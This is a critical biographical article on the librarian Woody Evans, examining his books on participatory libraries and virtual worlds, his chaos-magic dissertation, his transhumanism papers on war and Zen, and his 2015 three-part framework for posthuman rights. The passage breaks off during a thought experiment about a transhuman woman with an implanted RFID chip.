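# Woody Evans: librarian and writer on transhumanism and posthuman rights

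## Evans's career and his writing on libraries and virtual worlds

Woody Evans is an American academic librarian who has written on participatory libraries, online virtual worlds, transhumanism and the rights of posthumans. He is an assistant dean at the libraries of Texas Woman's University in Denton, Texas, which lists him as Kenneth Evans. He has published two handbooks for librarians, some short papers on transhumanist themes (including war and Zen), a 2015 paper on the rights a posthuman might hold, and a doctoral dissertation on the rhetoric of magic. Hardly anyone except his employers and the reviewers of his books has written about him, so his own texts are the main evidence for his views.

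Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities, and it has roots in humanism. Evans defines it roughly as the merging of technology with our bodies, together with the study of what would follow socially and politically. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) says the movement's core is the belief that the mind reduces to its biochemistry and, below that, to information. This differs somewhat from Evans's emphasis on improving the body, because it implies that the body may turn out to be unnecessary.

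Evans, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a posthuman as a future being whose basic capacities so exceed ours that it is no longer clearly human. The singularity is a predicted break in history caused by runaway technological change, usually through artificial intelligence. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea, stressed that the minds that exist after it might be so much more intelligent than ours that we could not follow their thoughts. This is a problem for anyone writing about posthuman rights in advance, because it is hard to list the protections a being needs without some picture of its life.

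Much of this discussion took place around the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism that Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in 2004. Its peer-reviewed journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Evans published four papers there between 2007 and 2014. The journal's readers, and presumably many of its reviewers, already took the prospect of posthumans seriously, so he could assume some things that he would have had to defend in a general philosophy journal.

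### From Tarrant County to Texas Woman's University

Evans's bylines give the outline of his career. In 2007, the year in which he also wrote a column for the trade magazine *Library Journal*, he was at Tarrant County College in Texas. He was still there in July 2009, when a post on the blog for his first book, *woodhead publishing* (2009), reproduced the publisher's order page, and the author's note in his second book, *About the Author*, describes him in 2011 as a public services librarian at the same college. By 2013 he was an assistant professor and librarian at Zayed University in Dubai. In 2014 he was a visiting arts and humanities librarian at the University of Texas at Arlington, and by 2015 he had moved to Texas Woman's University. (The publisher's current web pages for both books place him at Zayed, which is misleading about where he was when they came out.)

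The same author's note mentions earlier work for unnamed military and corporate organisations and calls him a "private researcher" as well as a librarian. It lists the places where he had published by then, mostly library magazines but also the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist periodical.

Evans earned his doctorate late, completing a PhD in rhetoric in August 2024 at the university that employed him (TWU, 2025). The same newsletter from the university's library school reported that he taught there as adjunct faculty and had become Assistant Dean for Research, Instruction, and Outreach at the university library. He had been promoted by December 2024, when the library's staff chart listed him in the post (TWU Libraries, 2024). He still held it in January 2026, with four people reporting to him directly and eleven indirectly across campuses in Denton,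 Dallas and Houston (TWU Libraries, 2026). He has written his philosophy alongside his job running the library's research help and teaching.

### Participation and "Library 3.0"

Chandos, which publishes books for information professionals, released his first book, *Building Library 3.0: Issues in Creating a Culture of Participation*, on 17 July 2009. The title plays on "Library 2.0", then a fashionable phrase among librarians. Pew Research Center quotes the usual definition, from a *Library Journal* article by Michael Casey and Laura Savastinuk, which describes a model of service that keeps changing on purpose, evaluates itself regularly, and invites users to help create the physical and virtual services they want. The "2.0" came from Web 2.0, a name for websites, such as blogs and social networks, whose users supply much of the content. According to Mason (2010), who reviewed the book in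 *The Electronic Library*, Evans chose "3.0" to stress that the changes would not stop at 2.0.

Evans used "participation" to mean that patrons do part of the librarian's work, which goes well beyond being consulted about opening hours. Libraries had mostly fitted the internet into their old functions, and Evans compared this to treating it as an online card catalogue that librarians compile and patrons consult. Mason develops the comparison, writing that patrons now want to comment on the cards, add new ones, know which cards their friends are using, and tear bits off to keep. In the "3.0" stage, they expect the collection to include their own writings, and they combine material into their own repositories to share with other people.

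Evans called one chapter "Folksonomic exchanges: authority of the people". A folksonomy is a classification built from tags that users choose, whereas a traditional catalogue depends on a scheme that professionals maintain. If readers' tags count, cataloguers no longer decide alone what an item is and what it belongs with. Evans (2009) describes the book as being about technology on the surface, but underneath about serving communities and opening the library's processes to its users. The last chapter accordingly turns from technology to old-fashioned service, with sections on helping people, working with information and teaching.

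As Mason reads it, the argument rests on patrons already using the new technologies and expecting the library to use them too, not on the technologies being good or even useful. The value of the practical advice therefore depends on what patrons use next. Evans gave chapters to mobile phones and QR codes, which became ordinary, and to Second Life, an online world built mostly by its residents, which remained a minority interest. The bookmark-sharing site del.icio.us, which he also introduced to readers, stopped accepting new bookmarks in 2017. A library that followed all of the advice equally would have wasted some of its effort, and it could not have predicted which part from patrons' habits in 2009. The claim about who should have a say in organising a collection is stronger, because it does not depend on any one platform lasting.

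### Information in virtual worlds

The 2009 book had one chapter on virtual worlds. Evans then wrote a whole book about them, *Information Dynamics in Virtual Worlds: Gaming and Beyond*, which was published on 15 June 2011. A virtual world here is an online place that people move through as avatars, the figures that represent them on the screen. Some are games with tasks and levels, while others, like Second Life, have no set goal.

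In the chapter *Info service inworld*, Evans repeats a line from his first book, "Virtual worlds are informational worlds". He jokes that librarians therefore have an unfair advantage in them over "mere slumlords, pimps, and pushers". The practical point is that newcomers know nothing of a virtual world's rules, money or manners and have to learn them from somebody.

Another chapter, *Inworld info desks*, divides the places where a newcomer can ask for help into official and unofficial channels. The company that built the world runs the official channels, which include its help features and its non-player characters, which are operated by software. The unofficial channels are the wikis, forums, fan pages, blogs and newsgroups that players run for one another, often outside the world itself. Evans cares about the quality of both because people act on what they learn there, and he judges information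 largely by what it allows them to do. With bad information, a game cannot progress, a business deal may fail and a simulation may be incomplete.

That test conflicts with some of a librarian's habits. Students usually learn to judge a source by its author and publisher, but in a virtual world the most useful guide may be a wiki page written by a fan under a pseudonym. The book's final chapters discuss how conventional skills in evaluating information fall short online.

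Evans calls *Information Dynamics in Virtual Worlds* "much more reportage and policy critique than theory", and says that he does not mean to support any one theoretical view as the main one. He goes through six with some impatience, asking what each is and why it matters to someone trying to get information to people. Under "hyperreality", the French theorist Jean Baudrillard's term for a life so full of media and simulation that people lose track of any base reality, he retells a story from the media critic Douglas Rushkoff. A mugger robbed Rushkoff outside his Brooklyn apartment on Christmas Eve. When Rushkoff posted a warning online, his neighbours were annoyed because the post could lower the price of their homes. The story involves no headset or avatar, and Evans uses it to suggest that people who deliberately enter simulated worlds are taking further something they already do at home.

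Two of the other headings in that opening chapter are transhumanism and actor-network theory, the French sociologist Bruno Latour's approach, which treats people, animals and things alike as actors in social networks. The theory seems well suited to writing about virtual worlds, where a person, a piece of software and a company's terms of service may all affect what an avatar does. In 2011 it was one of several ideas Evans drew on, but he relied on it much more in his later writing about rights.

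The second half of the book records his own attempts to reach other people in these worlds and trade information with them. He says it is not formal ethnography, which seems right, since one librarian's visits can show that a problem exists in a virtual library but not how common it is. In *After virtual worlds* he expects the next large development to be augmented reality, which lays information over a person's view of actual objects, and he thinks libraries will have to provide service in it and keep some record of it. In his *Conclusions* he predicts that it will spread through apps on phones and tablets, but cautions that futurism is "a shady business".

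Both books treat the physical and the virtual as blending into each other. Evans returned to the subject in 2016, when the IEET published his article arguing against treating cyberspace as independent. The best-known statement of the opposite view is John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), which told governments that they had no sovereignty online. The disagreement matters for rights because, if online life is part of ordinary life, people keep their existing rights and duties when they log in, and there is less reason to invent a separate set for life online.

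### Authority and non-human persons in chaos magic

Evans's dissertation, *Authority, Information Organization, and Posthumanism in the Rhetoric of Chaos Magic*, is related to his earlier work. Its subject, chaos magic, is a loose, individualistic form of occult practice that emerged in the United Kingdom in the 1970s as a response to formal ceremonial magic. Evans (2025) summarised the project in *The Rhetoric of Chaos Magic*, written for the newsletter of Societas Magica, a society for the academic study of magic. He began by observing that magic often works by persuasion, so it falls within the study of rhetoric. A magician may make arguments to a spirit, praise a god, or try to convince his or her own subconscious. Because chaos magic is seen as anarchistic, Evans also asked how anti-authoritarian its texts really are, and what part claims to authority play in their arguments.

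He limited himself to two writers often considered founders of the movement: Peter J. Carroll, through *Liber Null* and *Psychonaut*, and Phil Hine, through *Prime Chaos* and *Condensed Chaos*. He first read all four books closely and marked by hand each apparent appeal to authority. He noticed other themes too, so he also marked instances of posthumanism and of what he came to call information organisation, which he says leaped out at him as a librarian. Next he ran the texts through Voyant, a free program that counts terms and shows which occur together. The third step was bibliomancy, or divination by book. He divided a Tarot deck into four sets, drew a card from each, placed one in each book, and interpreted the results.

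Evans found that Carroll and Hine use authority differently. Carroll repeatedly calls sets and subsets of things into existence, such as mental states with their attendant spirits, and asserts his authority by sorting them. Evans calls this a "bootstrap ontology", an ad hoc account of what exists that the text itself produces. Hine's use of authority is humbler and, to Evans, "comfortingly banal". His books often use the words *group*, *ritual* and *people*, and much of his advice is about building trust, managing conflict and renting rooms for group work. Evans had also expected many speech acts, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for utterances that perform an action, as when an official pronounces a couple married. He found few, and suggests that they are more common in books of spells than in books about magic. He concludes that chaos magic, though hostile to authority, accepts some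 authority and tradition in a complicated way, and that its persuasive power sometimes depends on organising information and on appeals to non-human persons.

Most of the support for Evans's conclusions comes from the close reading. A high count for *group* shows that Hine wrote about groups, but only someone who has read the passages can say what he thought about leading them. Evans also added two of his three themes while reading the books that he then searched. This is normal in exploratory work, but it means that the counts are not an independent check on the themes. The Tarot draw is weaker still as evidence. The Moon was drawn for *Psychonaut*, for example, and Evans matched the card's associations of danger and deception with a passage about leaders who license their followers to act without responsibility. The pairing is suggestive, but a patient reader could probably have found a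 passage to suit almost any card. Two authors are also too few to represent a movement, and Evans names Lionel Snell and Josephine McCarthy as writers to study next.

Another reason he consulted the cards was that he wanted to treat the texts and oracles as conversation partners with agency of their own. This is posthumanism as Evans describes it, a broad approach to the relationship between humans and non-human persons, and it has little to do with Bostrom's future beings. He includes in it both transhumanism and the anti-humanism of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who criticises humanism as limiting, gendered and racist. He wants more respect for non-humans and admits that the work is, in some ways, "hiding an ecological agenda".

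The phrase "non-human persons" assumes that the things it covers are persons. The summary describes spirits, gods, comic-book superheroes and the Moon as parties that humans communicate with or that influence human affairs. The assumption may be harmless in a study of rhetoric, because a magician who addresses a god can reveal something about authority whether or not the god exists. A claim about rights needs more justification, because a right imposes duties on other people, who can reasonably ask why the thing counts as a person.

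## What transhumanism means in Evans's papers on war and Zen

Evans began writing about transhumanism for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* long before his dissertation, and the meaning he gives the word changes across his four papers there. In 2007 he treated transhumanism mainly as a vocabulary and searched a database for it. By the end of 2013 he was defining it by its ethics, so an army could own all the relevant machines and still not be transhumanist. The change matters for his later work on posthumans because the ethical definition includes the right of persons to modify themselves.

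### Searching the military journals

In *Singularity Warfare*, Evans (2007) examined how far transhumanist ideas had reached soldiers and military planners. He took five terms from the FAQ pages of the World Transhumanist Association, then the movement's main membership body: artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nanotechnology, posthuman and transhuman. He searched for them in EBSCOhost's Military & Government Collection, a database with the full text of nearly 300 periodicals and indexing for nearly 400. Of the 5,190 hits, 5,176 were for the three technical terms, 8 for "posthuman" and 6 for "transhuman".

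Ten of those 14 were book reviews, six of Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* and four of Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. Most of the hits therefore came from reviewers who had little choice but to use the word, because it was in the book's title. Evans concluded that military thinkers and policy makers were ignorant of transhumanism. He regretted this because he hoped its humanist side might improve how armies used technologies they were going to adopt anyway.

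The charge of ignorance goes well beyond the evidence. Evans searched only for exact words, so an article that used "transhumanism" but never "transhuman" would not have counted. He acknowledged that a better study would use more terms. Many of the hits for artificial intelligence came from engineering journals, such as one on knowledge and data engineering, and it is not obvious that these are good evidence about military thinking in either direction.

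An army can also know about and pursue human enhancement without calling it transhumanism. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, cited the 2007 finding more cautiously, as a sign that transhumanism had made little impact on openly available military literature and planning. He then described work at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, including a programme to find drugs and training that would keep a soldier's mind working for at least 96 hours without sleep, and possibly more than 168.

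Evans (2013), in *Singularity Terrorism*, published in August of that year, repeated the searches in the same database.

| Search term | 2007 study | 2013 recount | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2,563 | 4,655 | 1.8 times |
| Biotechnology | 1,662 | 7,009 | 4.2 times |
| Nanotechnology | 951 | 2,070 | 2.2 times |
| Posthuman and transhuman together | 14 | 15 | 1.1 times |
| All five terms | 5,190 | 13,749 | 2.6 times |

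He commented on the fifteenth hit, "Hey, it's progress!" He also searched the US military's public websites, this time including variants of the word. "Transhuman" and its variants gave fewer than 100 results, and "posthuman" gave fewer than 30 after he excluded accidental matches like "off-post humans". But "augmented reality" occurred nearly 1,900 times.

Evans now withdrew the charge, reasoning that the military was plainly interested in the technologies but did not call them transhumanist. He described such technologies as having a "transhuman provenance", meaning that a culture steeped in science fiction inspired and advanced them. One of his examples is Eyekon, a system from the early 2000s in which software on a soldier's wearable computer would mark friends and enemies in the weapon's sight and draw the soldier's eye to the most desirable target.

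The withdrawal was sensible, but the new numbers did not require it. Evans had mostly changed his test for ignorance. The technical terms had already produced 5,176 hits in 2007, which by his 2013 reasoning would have been enough to clear the military of ignorance at the time. He still maintains that there was evidence of ignorance in the past.

The growth in the technical terms is also hard to interpret. By 2013 the database covered 416 titles and 288 other sources, including speeches and government reports, and held about six more years of issues. Evans doesn't say how many articles it contained at either date, so readers can't calculate how often the terms appeared per article. Biotechnology might have become a much more common subject in military writing, or the database might have added many government reports that mention it. A count per thousand articles, restricted to the journals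 present at both dates, would have helped show which explanation was right.

"Provenance" has its own problem, because it covers almost anything. Artificial intelligence was a field of research in the 1950s, a generation before the cyberpunk novels that Evans has in mind, and much biotechnology concerns vaccines and crops. If an interest in these makes an army transhuman, "transhuman" means little more than "modern".

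### From a toolkit to a folly

Having found that armies already had the technology, Evans argued in the August paper that they should also adopt transhumanism as a "toolkit" for understanding a shift in power. Large armies took shape under older kinds of state, and they now faced small, scattered groups that could do great damage with ordinary tools. He thought armies should learn to decentralise. Cheap and powerful technology was becoming available to everyone, and an army organised in quick, networked cells might beat terrorists by copying how they work, provided it did not attack civilians and public utilities. The military might then spend less effort destroying things and more disrupting patterns. He concluded that armies could "probably" disrupt terrorists in this way.

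Transhumanism in this argument is mostly an attitude to tools. Evans places a moral limit on the tactics, the rule against attacking civilians, but does not derive it from transhumanism. It is also unclear how much transhumanism contributes, since a general could learn about decentralised networks from the history of guerrilla war.

Four months later, in *Swarms Are Hell*, Evans (2013) called militarised transhumanism "a folly or worse" unless humanist ethics guides how future wars are fought. He does not say that he has changed his mind, but he quotes his own hopeful line from 2007 as an example of the case for combining technology with warfare, and cites the August paper as one that presents transhumanism as a means to global order. He compares this sort of thinking to that of the American neoconservatives who wanted a world with a single dominant power. The comparison is critical, as he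 had just described the fracturing of Iraq.

The two papers are partly compatible, since the August paper is largely about how armies should organise themselves and the December paper is about what they may do to people. But Evans also writes in December that transhumanism "has little place in warfare", which is hard to reconcile with the August paper's advice that armies adopt it. The papers also disagree about the facts. According to the August paper, weaponisable technology is cheap and everywhere, but according to the December paper, only the dominant powers will have the robots.

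### The argument against transhumanist war

The December argument has five premises.

1. Transhumanism grew out of humanism and cannot be separated from it. Its principles therefore include morality, personal choice, individual liberty, general well-being, and the reduction of both involuntary suffering and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential).
2. Individual persons should have the right to modify themselves with technology. It does not follow that an organisation may modify itself by modifying the people in it.
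3. Armies need no consent, either from their soldiers or from their victims.
4. Any use of advanced technology that erodes the liberty, choice or well-being of non-combatants is contrary to transhumanism.
5. War does erode these things, and its main activity is killing people.

Evans concludes that warfare is anti-humanist and therefore anti-transhumanist, however advanced the equipment.

The claim about self-modification seems to me the soundest part when it is framed around whose body is affected. A person who takes a drug to stay awake is deciding about his or her own body, but an army that "modifies itself" in the same way is altering other people's bodies, and the right to do that belongs to them, not to the army. Evans applies the same reasoning to companies and governments. He also words the right to cover non-human persons, to accommodate anyone who favours "uplift", the idea of raising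 animals to something like human intelligence.

The premise about consent is too strong. Volunteers agree to join, even if they do not agree separately to each order or injection, and an army could in principle let them refuse an enhancement without penalty. But McIntosh gives a reason to doubt that they would stay free to refuse: competition might leave them no practical alternative. He also imagines an army muting its soldiers' inhibition against killing, perhaps irreversibly. A recruit who signed up at eighteen could hardly have consented to going home in that condition. So Evans's worry still applies to some enhanced soldiers, but not all, depending on how an army recruits them and what it does to them.

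Evans discusses two kinds of weapon that harm non-combatants. He argues that drones make killing easier and the law around it looser, and he cites the death of Abdulrahman al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in October 2011. In self-directed swarms, machines would choose whom to kill, without the mercy that a human fighter might show a mother protecting her children. Weapons of mass destruction kill indiscriminately, so they cannot promote the liberty or well-being of the civilians who die. His argument against these weapons is much stronger than his argument against drones, because a large nuclear weapon kills indiscriminately by its nature, whereas people can use a drone with more or less care, depending on who they are and what rules they follow. Evans asserts that war robots cannot be programmed with concern for civilians, but he does not show why a designer could not at least try.

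A defensive war is a harder test for the argument. Suppose an army invades a country, kills civilians, and means to rule the survivors by force. The defenders are volunteers who have agreed to their enhancements, and they aim their drones only at the invading troops. It is hard to say that the defenders should stop, judging by the principles on Evans's list. Those principles do count against the fighting, since the invaders suffer too and some may be conscripts. But they also count in favour of it, because if the defenders surrendered, the civilians would lose their liberty and many would probably die.

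Bostrom's list of transhumanist values supports the same mixed answer. Hughes (2007) reports in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* that the list includes peace and limits on weapons of mass destruction but makes global security a basic condition for everything else. People who held these values could consistently fight to keep an aggressor out.

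Evans allows that some wars may be necessary when he says that warfare is anti-life "whether sometimes necessary or not". If a war can be necessary, calling war anti-humanist cannot mean that nobody should ever fight one. It can still mean that every war does harm that a humanist has reason to prevent, and that this harm limits how even a just defender may fight. That weaker claim is plausible and fits his closing demand that ethics should inform future warfare, but it does not support the unqualified statement that transhumanism and war are opposed.

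McIntosh adds a complication that partly supports Evans. He applies the security dilemma, an idea from political science, to enhancement. If one state enhances its soldiers for defence, its neighbours cannot be sure of its motive and do the same, which leaves everyone less safe. But a country that refuses may fall behind, so the dilemma explains both why decent governments might enhance their troops and why it would be better if none did. Permission to fight off an invader therefore does not automatically include permission to spend years preparing enhanced soldiers in peacetime.

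Evans's prediction that only the dominant powers would have robots has also not come true. Ukraine has relied heavily on cheap drones to defend itself against Russia, the much larger neighbour that invaded it in 2022. This is closer to what Evans expected in August 2013 than to what he expected that December.

Some of the disagreement is about the definition. Hughes defines transhumanism as the view that people should use technology to transcend the limits of body and brain. Under that definition, a programme to build sleepless soldiers could be both transhumanist and wrong. Evans does not count such a programme as transhumanist because he also requires humanism. Members of the movement did not agree on that requirement, and Hughes describes vigorous discussions within the World Transhumanist Association about whether humanism was as important as its other commitments. The December argument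 works best against people who already accept the movement's declaration of principles, which does not let them welcome a weapon just because it is futuristic. Persuading an army that never accepted those principles would take a different argument.

### Sitting without an aim

Evans used the same ethical and historical definition the following year, against transhumanists who claimed Buddhism as an ally. Hughes helped lead the IEET's Cyborg Buddha project, which promotes discussion of how neuroscience and new neurotechnologies will affect happiness, spirituality and meditation. In *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*, Evans (2014) collected examples of people around the movement describing meditation as a technology. One calls it a tool for programming the self, and another compares it to a software upgrade. Michael LaTorra wanted transhumanists to understand spiritual experiences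 scientifically and then induce them at will.

Evans accepts that transhumanism resembles some religions, but he objects to counting Zen among them. Many transhumanists expect the singularity, much as Christians expect an end of the world as we know it. Transhumanists also hope to become godlike through materials and tools, which resembles the Eastern Orthodox idea of *theosis*, in which God makes people godlike.

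The central practice of Soto Zen is zazen, or seated meditation, done in the spirit of *shikantaza*, "just sitting". The meditator attends to breath and posture and lets distractions pass, without trying to gain anything. Evans quotes Dogen, the school's thirteenth-century Japanese founder, on a practice "that does not seek to make a buddha". The twentieth-century teacher Taisen Deshimaru likewise said that zazen has no object. Evans finds a similar emphasis on simplicity in the Rinzai school, which is better known for its koans, the paradoxical stories and questions that students work on. Transhumanists, by contrast, want to use meditation to upgrade their minds, which is not the practice Dogen described.

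This is a good argument against equating the two practices. But Evans concludes from it that "Buddhism is not transhumanist", reasoning that transhumanism is alien to zazen, which he calls the core practice of Buddhism. Zazen is the core practice of Zen, especially Soto. Pure Land Buddhists, who form a large tradition, call on the buddha Amitabha, traditionally with the aim of being reborn in his paradise. Evans mentions that Pure Land, like transhumanism, looks to a moment when people dissolve and are remade. He also grants that nirvana is a transformation, and that transhumanists would welcome the altered states Zen calls *kensho* and *satori*. These concessions limit his claim to zazen, not Buddhism as a whole.

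He also argues that transhumanism is not a Buddhist project because it grew out of Western humanism. That may be true of its origins, but a Buddhist can still adopt it, just as a Buddhist can have an operation even though modern surgery began in Europe.

Even within Zen, the inference is open to dispute. Evans quotes LaTorra as an example of the transhumanist view without mentioning that he is, according to Hughes, a Zen priest. Another priest, Jundo, replied to Evans's paper in *Zen and Transhumanism*, a 2021 forum post. Jundo agrees that nobody should use zazen as a tool, but argues that people who have sat without a goal can then get up and pursue goals, such as finding a medicine or repairing a social problem. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it accepts what Evans says about zazen but denies that zazen conflicts with wanting to improve human beings.

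Hughes, a former Buddhist monk, argues more broadly from doctrine that Buddhism and transhumanism are compatible. In Buddhist cosmology, humans can be reborn as gods and may eventually surpass them, so a posthuman is not especially shocking. Hughes retells a scripture in which Maitreya, the next Buddha, comes at a time when people live for 80,000 years in a peaceful and abundant world. He reads the Pure Land as a place that provides the material conditions for spiritual growth, and in an interview with Eskow, *Cyborg Buddha*, he called Buddhist transhumanism a "Pure Land effort". In *Buddhism and Our Posthuman Future* (2019), he adds that Buddhism discourages grasping but allows people to use medicine to live longer. He also points out that modernising Buddhists have themselves presented meditation as a technology of enhancement, which would mean that the habit Evans attacks did not begin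 with the transhumanists.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A story in which people live for 80,000 years is not an instruction to Buddhists to extend their own lives, and Maitreya's world also passes away. Hughes finds elements of transhumanism compatible with some element of most world faiths, including their fundamentalist forms. Compatibility in that sense is easy to establish, and Evans, who allows that Buddhism and transhumanism "may not be incompatible", has not really denied it. He and Hughes disagree more about whether meditation keeps its value when people take it out of its setting and use it as a means to an end.

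On that question, Hughes concedes that the religious objection to "push-button Zen" is cogent, because someone who has meditated alongside other seekers for twenty years gets something that a brain implant would not supply. He told Eskow that magnetic stimulation of the brain might produce a feeling of oneness with one's surroundings, but that this was not enlightenment and would not change anyone's moral behaviour. He would still let people use such methods, much as mountaineers carry a phone in case they need a helicopter.

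Borrmann (2023), in *Reflections on Perspectives of Transhumanism, Buddhist Transhumanism, and Buddhist Modernism*, reaches a view similar to Evans's without relying on Soto. She draws mainly on contemporary Tibetan teachers and grants that nothing in Buddhist teaching forbids science and technology. She objects that transhumanists want to change material conditions, whereas Buddhists want to change how people relate to them. Many transhumanists also hope to upload their minds and live forever as the same individual, while Buddhists regard belief in a lasting, separate self as a delusion to overcome. These objections apply to far more of Buddhism than an argument about zazen can.

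It does not apply to every transhumanist, though. Hughes also rejects the permanent self, and told Eskow that anyone who wants to be immortal may not understand what "you" really are. But Hughes's view of the self does not answer Borrmann's further point that the Buddhist goal is a state that depends on no cause or condition, so a person whose contentment relies on a working implant has not reached it.

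## Rights to be, to do and to have: Evans's 2015 framework

In his December 2013 paper on war, Evans asserted that persons have a right to modify themselves, but he did not say what a right is. Evans (2015) gave an account of rights in *Posthuman Rights*. He sorted them into three kinds, placed them in settings he called domains, and asked which rights a posthuman could have.

Evans does not explain how he came to the subject, so any history of it has to be inferred from his citations and earlier work. He cites only one of his own works, *Why they won't save us* (2014), a short essay on comic-book superheroes. Superman could end human trafficking, yet it continues in his world. Evans explains this by saying that superheroes are conservative, in that they protect what is already good and leave human institutions alone. Characters who try to remake the world are usually villains. One of them,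 Marvel's High Evolutionary, plans to set off a bomb that would push all of humanity to a higher stage of evolution, and Evans objects that doing this without people's permission is "certainly unethical". He ends the essay by asking whether people with transhumanist technologies will prefer to conserve the good or to push for something better.

Evans had already raised the same objection about permission against armies that alter their soldiers. He therefore probably came to rights by thinking about what powerful beings may do to weaker ones and what they ought to do for them. In the war paper he also asks in passing whether a drone would have social agency under actor-network theory, which he uses much more in the 2015 paper. But the 2015 paper does not cite the war paper, so this connection is a guess.

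*Teknokultura*, an online journal of sociology and politics edited by a research group at the Complutense University of Madrid, received the paper on 29 April 2015 and accepted it on 12 July. The paper's first page links to an "open peer review". Under the journal's *Peer Review Process*, at least two evaluators from outside the editorial committee read each manuscript that passes a first check, and authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The journal then publishes the reviews anonymously alongside the article, according to its *Journal History*.

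### The three dimensions

Evans starts from Rousseau, who thought that a man who renounces his liberty also renounces his rights, and from then on he uses "rights" and "liberties" almost interchangeably. He says that people have them in three dimensions:

- Being rights (BGR) are rights to exist and to maintain or change aspects of one's identity.
- Doing rights (DNR) are rights to act, for example by expressing opinions or reproducing.
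- Having rights (HVR) are rights to own things or to have access to them. His examples are clean water, weapons and healthcare.

Evans calls the rights to be, to do and to have the "3Rs". He considers rights to be and to do more often natural, and rights to have more often civil, because rights to have change with the materials available.

The three kinds of rights also depend on one another. People who argue for a human right to water, or to weapons for self-defence, usually say they need these things to survive, so they defend a right to have by appealing to a right to be. Evans also writes that a right to "do" agriculture depends on the right to "have" food.

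The scheme reworks John Locke's natural rights to life, liberty and estate, which Locke also listed as life, health, liberty and possessions. Evans puts life and health under "being" and property under "having". Liberty is harder to place because, as he says, it is central to all rights, but he puts it under "doing", in the sense of freedom to act.

Evans broadens Locke's "life" to include changing who one is, which matters a great deal to transhumanists and clearly covers the right to self-modification. He expands "estate" to include water and healthcare that a person may not yet have. Locke counted estate among the natural rights, whereas Evans thinks that rights to have things usually come from civil society.

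Evans calls the three kinds of rights "dimensions" and writes of people having positions on three axes, but he gives no scale, and in practice he lists particular rights that a person either has or lacks. How a right is classified also depends on how it is worded. Health is a kind of being, but healthcare is something to have, and a right to go somewhere could be a right to do something or a right to be there. This ambiguity is harmless if the three kinds are a checklist for noticing what a being might need. It would be a problem if other conclusions depended on the classification, but Evans draws only the loose generalisation about natural and civil rights.

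### Liberties and claims

Evans calls the 3Rs a field of liberties, but many of his examples are not liberties as legal philosophers usually use the word. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it, and a claim if someone else owes them a duty. Suppose two patrons reach for a library's only copy of a novel. Each has a liberty to take it, and neither has to give way. Once one patron checks it out, that patron has a claim against the other, who must now leave it alone.

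The right to express opinions is a liberty to speak, normally together with a claim that nobody silence the speaker. The right to reproduce is similar, and it doesn't require any particular person to help. Most people who defend a right to bear arms mean a liberty to own them and a claim that the government not take them away, but they don't expect the government to supply them. The right to exist is mainly a claim that others not kill. The right to healthcare is a more demanding claim, because somebody has to provide the care. A right to clean water could be a claim that nobody pollute the water or that somebody provide it.

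Evans does not make this distinction, which causes a problem in his discussion of gold. He says that few people would claim a having right to gold, since it is rare and nobody needs it to survive. This is true of a claim to receive gold. But a woman who owns a gold ring has an ordinary right not to have it stolen, and Evans puts property under having too. His survival test is a reasonable way to decide what people should provide for one another, but it is little help in deciding what they may keep.

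The same ambiguity affects his conclusion that posthumans will be free to be, do and have. A posthuman's right to be might mean only that it does no wrong by existing. It might mean that humans must not destroy it, or that they must supply the electricity it needs. The first would give it almost no protection, because everybody else could still be free to switch it off. Evans must mean at least the second, since he says that humans must recognise posthumans' rights, but he gives no argument for the third.

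### Domains and animals

A domain is a setting in which someone can have rights. Evans takes his two main domains, natural and civil, from Thomas Paine, who held that natural rights are the foundation of civil rights. Because civil rights differ between countries and cultures, there are many civil domains. Evans suggests that a domain could also exist just among computer hackers, within a military order, or in a canoe on a private lake, and he concludes that the number of domains is effectively infinite.

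Evans supposes that natural rights are the most fundamental domain and assumes that they are universal and unchanging. In his view, people discover these rights, and may have missed some or believed in others that do not exist. He does not try to settle where rights come from, or whether the natural domain is somehow embedded in all the others.

He applies the distinction to animals. People sometimes credit animals with natural rights, he says, but it is hard to think of an animal with civil rights. The law may protect animals from torture, but they cannot hold public office, apart from Caligula's horse Incitatus and joke candidates such as Duke the Dog of Cormorant. He concludes that animals may have the 3Rs, but only in the natural domain.

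Holding office is a poor test of civil rights, since young children have them but cannot hold office. A law against torturing animals is also part of a country's civil law, so it seems to give animals the civil rights that Evans says they lack. He could fairly reply that a law can protect something without giving it rights, as when a city forbids an owner to demolish a historic house. But he would then need a way to distinguish a protected animal from a protected house, and his list of domains does not provide one.

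He also weakens the word "only" almost immediately. The theorist Donna Haraway objects that talk of animal rights tends to treat animals as honorary humans, and suggests that the category of labour might serve them better. Evans extends this into a domain of labour rights, in which animals could have the 3Rs as workers. A legislature or police department would probably have to grant a police dog the right to rest or to a decent retirement, and that right would then be hard to keep out of the civil domain. It would be more defensible to say that animals can have some civil rights, but not those they could never use, such as standing for election. Evans's framework allows this because it doesn't require members of a domain to have every right in it.

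### Rights as compositions

Evans draws on Latour's actor-network theory, which he takes to imply that nobody can sensibly separate the human elements of a social network from the rest. Every thing in the network, including every person, is a composition made up of its relations with the others. Evans asks readers to consider that rights and their domains, "as we experience them", may be compositions too. A reader's right to borrow a library book, for instance, would consist of a plastic card, a database record, a rule about who may join, and a librarian who follows the rule. The card and the record are objects, but borrowing could not work as it does without them.

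Evans's own example is a thought experiment about a transhuman woman. She has a surgically implanted RFID chip, which communicates by radio, in the back of her right hand. It lets her open electronic locks at a distance, pay for coffee with a hand signal, and generate rhythmic beats that relieve stress. A stigma, a wound like those of Christ, has miraculously appeared in her left palm. It signifies her deepening *theosis*, the process of becoming godlike that Evans had discussed in his paper on Zen.

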